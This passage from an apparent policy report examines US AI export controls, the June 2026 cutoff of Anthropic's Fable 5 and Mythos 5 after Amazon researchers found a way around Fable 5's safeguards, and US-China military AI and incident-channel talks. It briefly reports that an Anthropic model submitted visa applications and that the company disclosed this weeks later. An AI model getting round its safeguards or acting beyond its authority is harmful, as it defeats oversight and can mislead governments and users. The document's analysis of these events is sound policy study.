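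China may be reluctant to buy because it distrusts American assurances, or because of an industrial policy that it would have followed anyway. The industrial policy is older. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and added a third phase worth 344 billion yuan in May 2024, when Biden was president and the H20 was freely on sale.

The two explanations also predict different behavior when supply reopens. A buyer that only fears another ban would stock up, because chips it already has will keep working. A government that wants its own chipmakers to grow would discourage purchases, because that is when foreign chips would take the most sales from domestic ones. Beijing discouraged purchases, while Chinese companies kept using American chips abroad, so the reluctance came mainly from the state.

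Distrust of the United States still played some part. Companies that write their software for Nvidia's chips face a costly switch if the supply stops, and a stockpile only postpones it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a reason for caution even if it expected the supply to continue. Earlier American measures against the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei had also strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing would probably have protected its chipmakers even if the United States had been perfectly reliable, but the reversals of 2025 made it easier to persuade Chinese companies to go along. Whichever motive mattered more, American chips are a weak inducement to offer China in return for restraint on AI.

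### The offer to friendly countries

The second Trump administration promised friendly countries an abundant supply of American AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, and the American AI Export Program was to sell them as a complete package, or "stack". According to Scott and Pan, Michael Kratsios announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that leading AI companies in partner countries could build their products into the American package. He also announced financing for buyers through the World Bank and American government lenders, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help them use AI in public services.

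The State Department also led Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains. Its declaration has brought together 24 governments, according to Kerry (2026) in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Like the summit texts, the declaration expresses shared intent.

On June 1, 2026, Scott and Pan published advice that Washington should stress its reliability more than its superiority and give partners better assurances that their AI services would continue through political disputes. Eleven days later, the government cut off all foreign users from Anthropic's two most capable models.

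### How the June 2026 cutoff happened

Anthropic had treated its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release because they were skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it began letting selected organizations use them to repair their own systems, under a program called Project Glasswing. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the program started with 12 American launch partners, added about 40 more American companies, and then grew to an administration-approved list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas.

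Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations, and trust began to decline. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China, which Anthropic removed when officials asked it to. According to The Washington Post, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

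That release came on June 9. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else, and then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

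The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., spoke of a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said in the same article that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. A senior White House official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort".

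Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it had shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
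|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | The public, worldwide | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Export controls | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Second letter from Lutnick | No customers | Approved American organizations, including their foreign staff |
| June 30 | Government lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | Approved American organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | The public, worldwide | Approved American organizations; talks continue on foreign partners |

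Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how Fable 5 came back. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. In more than 99 percent of cases, the classifier blocks the method Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

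Foreign users had no part in these negotiations, and the restored access was conditional. Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, DW reported. A hospital in Toronto could lose Fable 5 because of a dispute between a company in San Francisco and officials in Washington. OpenAI had also just released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

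Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Strictly speaking, Washington broke no promise to the EU, because the offer came from a company. But Washington had approved the earlier list of overseas organizations, and those also lost access. By September, during the dispute over British testing, Anthropic was again offering its newest Mythos model only to American organizations.

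### An old law put to a new use

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a license requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

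Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The method was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or code behind it. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

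Lawyers disagree about how strong the government's case was. Lawfare found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and an essay in Harvard Law Review argued that giving access to a model does not meet the department's own definition of releasing technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

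The form of the order matters more to a foreign government than whether a court would have upheld it, because an is-informed letter needs no public notice or vote. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter also did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State Department, which runs Pax Silica, therefore had no guaranteed opportunity to object on behalf of its partners. Members of Congress had to ask who in the administration could decide to restore access, in a letter of June 18 published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

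### Whether the danger justified the order

The government had serious reasons to act. It suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Such a group could use the model to attack American systems, or train another model on its answers to copy its abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been told about the way around Fable 5's safeguards and had refused to fix it. Kessler denied that the order rested on Jassy's phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

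Within three weeks, the order also led Anthropic to block the reported method and agree to closer cooperation with the government. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

Anthropic's main objection was that the reported method gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it also reports that researchers at CAISI, the government testing center Kessler had named as responsible for assessing such risks, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

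Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend. If the danger was a way around the safeguards, an American criminal could use it just as a foreign one could. A ban that covered Canadians and Germans was far too broad if the concern was Chinese espionage, and Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China. The company also said that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about Fable 5. Officials may have chosen nationality because export control law let them restrict foreigners' access immediately, whereas they had no quick way to order a recall for everyone.

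In January the Trump administration opened the way for sales of H200 chips to China, and in June it cut off Britain and Japan from a commercial model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the June move "baffling" because the administration had been loosening export controls on other advanced technology, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. There may be a rationale for treating the two differently, since a chip does not find software flaws by itself, but an ally would have struggled to predict one decision from the other.

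The order may also have made the United States less secure. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren estimates that defenders have roughly three to eight months to repair their systems before China has similar models. American bases in Japan rely on local power, water and communications, so flaws in Japanese networks endanger American forces too. If defenders have only three months, the 18 days under export controls used up a fifth of that time.

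### What Ottawa and Brussels said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the cutoff on June 14, on the way to the G7 summit in Evian. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said, but Canada would be wrong to accept it without learning from it and diversifying. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, note that Carney tied the cutoff to a wider effort to rely less on the United States, which buys more than 70 percent of Canada's exports.

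Carney blamed dependence rather than American bad faith. That fits Daryl Press's view that governments judge one another by power and interests more than by past conduct. He may also have been speaking tactfully, because the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico was up for renewal and negotiators were about to meet in Evian.

The European Commission was more critical. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" and said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). Another commissioner, Teresa Ribera, told MLex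 (2026) that the cutoff showed the need for technological sovereignty.

At the G7 summit, however, European leaders asked for more American AI in the same week that they warned against relying on it. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued for shared access, saying that American models and European industrial AI were complementary and that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models safely (The National, 2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, discussed with Amodei how Europe could regain access and expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

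### Hedging that can be counted

Many governments were spending money on alternatives to American supply, as would be expected if they distrusted it, but most of the spending plans that commentators linked to the cutoff predate it.

| Plan | Size | Why June did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act 2.0 | €120 billion of investment through 2035; a fifth of the world's most advanced chips by 2030 | The Commission presented it days before the cutoff |
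| EU data center expansion | Three times current capacity within five to seven years | Part of the same package |
| National "sovereign AI" projects | 135 projects with public money in 46 countries | Kerry's count appeared on July 1, too soon for new programs to account for much of it |
| Public AI infrastructure worldwide | Tens of billions of dollars over five years | Scott and Pan reported it on June 1 |
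| Canadian trade diversification | Twice the current non-American exports within ten years | Carney had already set the goal |

DigiconAsia reports the European figures and says both laws still need 18 to 24 months of negotiation between the European Parliament and the member states, so the cutoff could affect how much of the package survives. Final laws stronger than the Commission's proposals would be better evidence of a response to the June cutoff than anything officials said that month.

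The plans that predate the cutoff may still be a hedge against the United States. Allies' fear of an American "kill switch" also predates it, and Kerry had already heard foreign diplomats complain that Project Glasswing at first admitted only Americans. But governments also subsidize domestic AI for jobs, growth and prestige, so the number of projects doesn't show how much of the money is meant as a hedge. Many of the projects also run on American chips, so they replace one kind of dependence on the United States with another.

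The June cutoff gave most users little reason to leave American suppliers because Anthropic's other models stayed online, which kept the loss small. If a European company values a year of Fable 5 at 100 and a year of the next best model at 80, an 18-day cutoff costs it about 1, plus the trouble of switching twice. Even a cutoff like that every year would not justify paying much for a European alternative. A sovereign model is worth its price only as protection against a longer cutoff or one that covers all American models, and nobody has the experience to estimate the odds of either.

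An alternative would also have to be good enough to use. Szczepanski (2026) argues in *Fable 5* that Europe has plenty of strategies and plans but lacks the technological results that would free it from decisions made elsewhere. Spread evenly over ten years, the €120 billion for chips would come to €12 billion a year, whereas Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion in a single funding round.

Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, compares the cutoff to Edward Snowden's disclosures that year about American surveillance. Barack Obama reassured Americans that one of the programs did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and a third is under review. This precedent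 suggests that distrust can outlast the policy that caused it by more than a decade. But American companies still dominate the cloud market, which suggests that customers can keep buying for years from a supplier they distrust.

The Decoder reports that some European researchers want large joint investments in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 online, because the company had to obey the export order. Countries could use trade policy to penalize the US government for such an order, but only if they supply something the United States needs, as Japan and the Netherlands do. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that if Washington restricted chips for its allies, those two countries might stop cooperating on new controls over the chipmaking equipment that China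 wants to buy.

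## Military AI and incident talks with China

The United States has made promises about how its armed forces will use AI, whereas most of its AI promises to allies are about what it will share. China has more reason than any other country to care whether Washington keeps the military promises. The United States has made them in declarations open to many countries and in direct talks with Beijing. After January 2025 the Trump administration let the declarations lapse and, after a long gap, resumed the talks.

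### The declaration and the conferences

In February 2023, the State Department presented a draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. It released a revised text that November. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration, and most of the countries that did were American allies and partners.

The endorsing governments promised to review military AI for compliance with international law and to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They also promised to train personnel not to trust a system's output too readily, test systems throughout their working lives, and ensure they could switch off any that behaved in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text left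 that out.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate process, the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose texts are not legally binding.

| Text | Date | Governments in support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration | November 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | No |
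| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The second Trump administration has not publicly renounced the 2023 declaration, but it appears to have stopped promoting it. In November 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting a similar one a year earlier. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces that moving too slowly on AI was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not quite do what people intend. A month later the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain.

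Support for the REAIM texts fell by more than 40 percent between Seoul and A Coruña, so many other governments held back too. Several delegates told reporters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This is hearsay from unnamed people, and fear of falling behind Russia and China could also explain the hesitation. But it is one of the few reported cases of partners promising less on AI because they were unsure of the United States.

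### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. Their officials met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and had not met again when Biden left office eight months later, so the talks had stalled well before the change of president.

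The two countries' leaders achieved more when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments made this public. The affirmation covers only the final decision, so a military could honor it and still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response. An error at either stage could mislead the person who decides.

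Biden made this promise to China with two months left in office, when partners can normally rely least on a president's promises. But it required nothing new of the United States, which had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 nuclear strategy. In December 2024 Congress also stated in its annual defense act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The promise therefore had more support at home than most political declarations do.

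### Three meetings in 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Formal talks on AI began only in September, four months after the Beijing meeting. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade negotiations in the United States.

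In saying "first", the ministry left out the earlier Geneva talks, unless it meant only the first talks under the trade mechanism. Xi, by contrast, told Trump at the September summit that the two sides could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

Which part of government runs the talks may matter more than how many are held. In 2024 the White House and the State Department sent officials to meet China's foreign ministry. In 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side alongside tariff negotiations. This keeps AI regularly on the agenda while trade talks continue, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. In September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months. The arrangement also makes economic officials, who do not command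 the armed forces, responsible for AI.

The September summit produced two agreements on AI: a dialogue about its risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced both, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

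Trump's public position was less cooperative. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described him as resisting curbs on AI during the summit while Xi urged safeguards. Within days of Xi's departure, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At about the same time, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through the inter-governmental dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

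That was not quite a reversal, since Trump did not cancel the dialogue or the channel. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he had said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government can agree to warn a rival about accidents and refuse limits on what it builds without contradicting itself. But a Chinese official forecasting American policy had to decide whether Trump's remarks or Bessent's negotiations were the better guide.

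By late October the two governments were reportedly discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the Shenzhen meeting (The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026). On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, however, that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

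Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced tighter chip controls. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the visit to oppose global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He called it one of the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

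### What Bessent said the presidents agreed

In that one interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

A rule requiring human involvement could cover every military decision or only the launch of major operations. Suppose a ship's defenses detect 30 incoming missiles and have 20 seconds to respond. If the rule covers every decision, an officer may need to approve each shot, which leaves less than a second for each. If it covers only the launch of major operations, the ship can fire automatically, because a human decided to send it there.

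The narrower reading is more likely. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that American commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but they need not approve every shot. The broad reading would have required a large change in American practice, and Bessent mentioned no such change. The narrow reading would require little beyond what both militaries already want, since neither wants software to start a war unprompted.

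### The two accounts side by side

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, does not mention an understanding on military decisions. The table compares the Chinese statements from September and November with the White House's September text and Bessent's November remarks.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Reported by |
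|---|---|---|---|
| September: dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed | Both |
| September: date of the next round | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 | Both, with different wording |
| September: channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed | Both |
| September: name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Calls it AI throughout | United States only |
| November: exchange of testing methods | Expected, according to Bessent | Not mentioned | United States only |
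| November: AI to stay under human control | Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command" | Xi says AI must always remain under human control | Both, as a general aim |
| November: humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned | United States only |
| November: action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" | Not in Bessent's reported remarks | Agreed | China only |

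*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which match almost word for word apart from the name and the date. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks concern only systems far beyond human ability.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments wanted to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. It attributed a more specific plan, to sign a memorandum on preventing crises, to the Chinese statement. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but a line of communication between the armed forces would be useful if an AI system caused a military accident.

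China's silence about the November understanding does not prove that Bessent invented it. Governments write these accounts to emphasize what they want remembered. Xi may have regarded his general remark about human control as also covering military decisions, or he may have agreed in conversation to something his armed forces did not want in print. Bessent may also have presented a general remark as a specific agreement to show that the trip had achieved something.

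Whichever is right, the November understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement, because a partner can hardly hold China to a promise it has not acknowledged. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump and Xi had another opportunity to put something about AI in writing in Shenzhen, where they issued a peace declaration with Vladimir Putin on the same day. In it, the three governments repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war among its contents, but not AI. Putin said the document would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump,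 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel exists

There is good evidence for one session of the dialogue, the one at the September trade talks. China announced it, and the American text refers to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one.

The evidence for a November session is much weaker. Before the trip, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterward, neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's reported remarks mentioned a separate session. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the session, officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have missed a date they had set only two months earlier. As of December 5, nobody outside the two governments can be sure that the November round took place.

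The channel seems to have been unfinished just before the summit. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media, says Bessent stated on November 10 that the two countries were still establishing it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz had pointed to similar gaps about what would count as an incident and what each side would tell the other.

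When Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, they published details of the equipment at each end and the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Washington and Beijing may have settled the equivalent details for an AI channel in private. If they have not, they have only agreed to create one.

An AI channel also has a difficulty that the 1963 hotline did not, because a government knows when it has launched a missile but may not know what a company's model has done. The channel can therefore be no faster than the reporting of incidents inside each country. One of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications in August 2026, for example, and the company did not tell the State Department until October 8. If the model had been filling in forms on a Chinese government website, the same delay would have prevented Washington from warning Beijing for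 more than five weeks.

### Chinese views of American reliability

Chinese officials have complained for years that Washington does not do what it says. At a press conference in March 2024, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked where America's "credibility as a major country" was if it said one thing and did another. He was complaining about American sanctions and trade restrictions that, in Beijing's view, contradicted President Biden's assurances that he did not seek conflict. His complaint was about a gap between words and conduct within a single administration, rather than a policy reversal after an election.

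The tone was warmer in late 2026, but the same concern remained. In Shenzhen, Xi said that keeping up the momentum depended on "concrete action to implement the consensus" between the two presidents. On Taiwan, he asked the United States to "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent on November 10. He said relations had gone through ups and downs for more than a decade and quoted a Chinese saying that the future is bright but the road is winding, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

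Scholars were a little more direct. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that personal diplomacy between the leaders was important, but that the working groups and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A government that fully trusted the relationship between the two presidents would need such an effort less. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese observers made cooperation conditional on both countries upholding equality, respect and mutual benefit.

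None of these speakers said publicly that China was discounting American promises on AI because a new president might revoke them. They had reason not to, because officials and state media were trying to preserve a friendly period with Trump. Analysts outside China were freer to mention American politics. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported that they saw "shifting political dynamics in Washington" as a threat to the détente, along with the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal.

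Chinese officials' requests are better evidence than their compliments. In October, Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). An American president would find it harder to undo rules that many countries had adopted than an understanding with Xi. But China risks little by asking for something that Trump refuses, as was also true of its position at the UN in September.

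### American doubts about China

American officials distrust China for a different reason. Xi has led the country since 2012, so they worry more that his government will quietly break his promises than that a successor will abandon them. Two promises he made in Washington in September 2015 still shape their view.

China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking. Security companies saw such attacks on American targets fall for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The trade war began that year, so any breach could have been retaliation as much as bad faith. Xi Jinping also said that China did not intend to militarize the islands it was building in the Spratlys, in the South China Sea, but it has since placed missiles there.

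Crisis lines have a poor record as well. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to answer their calls. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart about the Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

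Bessent's remarks in November reflect this distrust. He said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he described his view of the relationship as "very realistic". A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also unusually hard to check from outside, because a weapon looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

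### Why a cheap channel can survive low trust

The incident channel may still work between governments that trust each other this little, because a false alert usually harms the receiver much less than a secret breach of a limit on AI. The following simple calculation shows the difference, using illustrative numbers as in the earlier examples.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that one country's AI system does something the other could mistake for an attack. Without an explanation, the chance of a clash is 20 percent, and a clash would cost the country that misread the incident 100 units. An honest alert halves that chance and so saves 10 units on average. A dishonest alert wastes time and costs 2. Keeping the channel open costs 0.05 a year. If h is the chance that an alert is honest, the channel is worth

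0.1 × [10h − 2(1 − h)] − 0.05 = 1.2h − 0.25

units a year. It is worth keeping as long as h is at least 21 percent. In the earlier stag hunt, the partner had to be 86 percent sure of American cooperation. Two governments could therefore disbelieve most of what they told each other and still have reason to keep the line open, at a level of trust that would rule out a limit on training.

An American policy reversal would also do China less harm if it ended incident talks than if it ended an agreement to limit AI development. If a new president stopped answering the channel, China would lose the future benefit and little else. In a repeated game, this means that China's payoff when only it cooperates (the sucker's payoff) is almost the same as its payoff when neither side does (the punishment payoff), so a reversal without warning would do little extra harm. China would be far worse off if it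 had held back a model for a year under an agreement that Washington then abandoned, because the American lead would have grown and China could not recover the time.

The calculation leaves out the sender's reasons for staying silent. An alert reveals that a government or one of its companies has lost control of a system, and may reveal what the system can do. A government that expects an incident to stay hidden will be tempted to say nothing. The channel is most useful when the other side will notice the incident anyway and the only question is whether it was deliberate.

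A channel that requires little commitment is also easy to suspend. China's record suggests that it closes lines of communication to show displeasure, often over Taiwan, and it can do so because it loses little by closing them in ordinary times. The channel could therefore survive years of mutual suspicion and still be unavailable in a crisis, when it would matter most.

### How far Trump continued Biden's policy

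Under presidents from both parties, the United States has told China that humans should keep control of the most dangerous military decisions, and has opened talks with it on AI risk. Trump has therefore not simply reversed whatever Biden promised. His administration refused to sign with 35 governments in A Coruña, but reached its own arrangements with Beijing within eight months.

Continuity was far from complete, however. The governments held no formal dialogue on AI for the 28 months between the Geneva meeting and the September 2026 session, the first eight of them under Biden. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as Trump's achievement and did not, in his reported remarks, link it to the Lima statement or mention nuclear weapons. Trump seems to have started again rather than kept a promise he inherited. This is reassuring to a partner about the direction of American policy, but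 not about what happens in the years between one arrangement and the next.

Shared interest explains the pattern better than respect for a predecessor's word, as Daryl Press's theory would predict. Neither country wants an accidental war, and the promises made so far don't require either to give up a weapon or a model. No American candidate has campaigned against human control of nuclear weapons, whereas Trump did campaign against Biden's executive order on AI. Because these promises require so little of Washington, their survival is only weak evidence that it would keep one that required restraint.

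China may also be partly responsible for the continuity. Xi was the Chinese leader in both Lima and Shenzhen, and Chinese statements throughout 2026 used the same phrase about keeping AI under human control. If Beijing raised the subject with each president, the agreement would look continuous even if nobody in Washington was trying to preserve it.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the future of the tariff truce also unsettled. Both governments published the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. If they publish a similar one on military decisions in Miami, the next American president will inherit a written promise, and China will have acknowledged its part in it.

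## Arrangements that could outlast a change of policy

An arrangement can make an American promise worth more to other states by lowering the chance of a reversal, giving them more warning of one, or reducing what they lose when one happens. Most proposals do only one of these well, and several of the strongest depend on technology that nobody has built.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Chance of reversal | Warning | Partner's loss |
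|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Bills and drafts | Lower, because repeal needs Congress | Long before a repeal, none before weak enforcement | Unchanged |
| Senate treaty | None on AI | Slightly lower | Whatever notice the text requires | Smaller if the notice is long enough |
| State safety laws | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois | No president can repeal them, but Congress can override them | As long as a bill or lawsuit takes | Smaller, because companies keep disclosing |
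| Notice period or fixed term | Common in treaties, rare in AI promises | Little changed | Longer | Smaller |
| Inspection and chip tracking | Inspection is feasible, but no American AI agreement uses it | Lower for secret breaches, unchanged for open exits | Earlier discovery of a secret breach | Smaller |
| Chips that enforce limits | Proposed | Lower for sudden exits | The time it takes to make unrestricted chips | Smaller, unless one side secretly disables the limits |
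| Assets held abroad as security | Proposed | Lower if the forfeit is large enough | None | Little changed |
| Small reciprocal steps | In use, for example in joint testing | Unchanged | None | Small from the start |

### A treaty or a statute

Only a president can send a treaty to the Senate, and Trump, who opposes international oversight of AI, is unlikely to send one on AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the president will still negotiate treaties, and the 67 Senate votes needed to approve one would require Republican support. A treaty is unlikely before 2029, and a later president could claim the power to withdraw from it.

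A statute is a nearer prospect. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would give CAISI, the federal testing center, a basis in law and a director appointed by the secretary of commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office says would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk.

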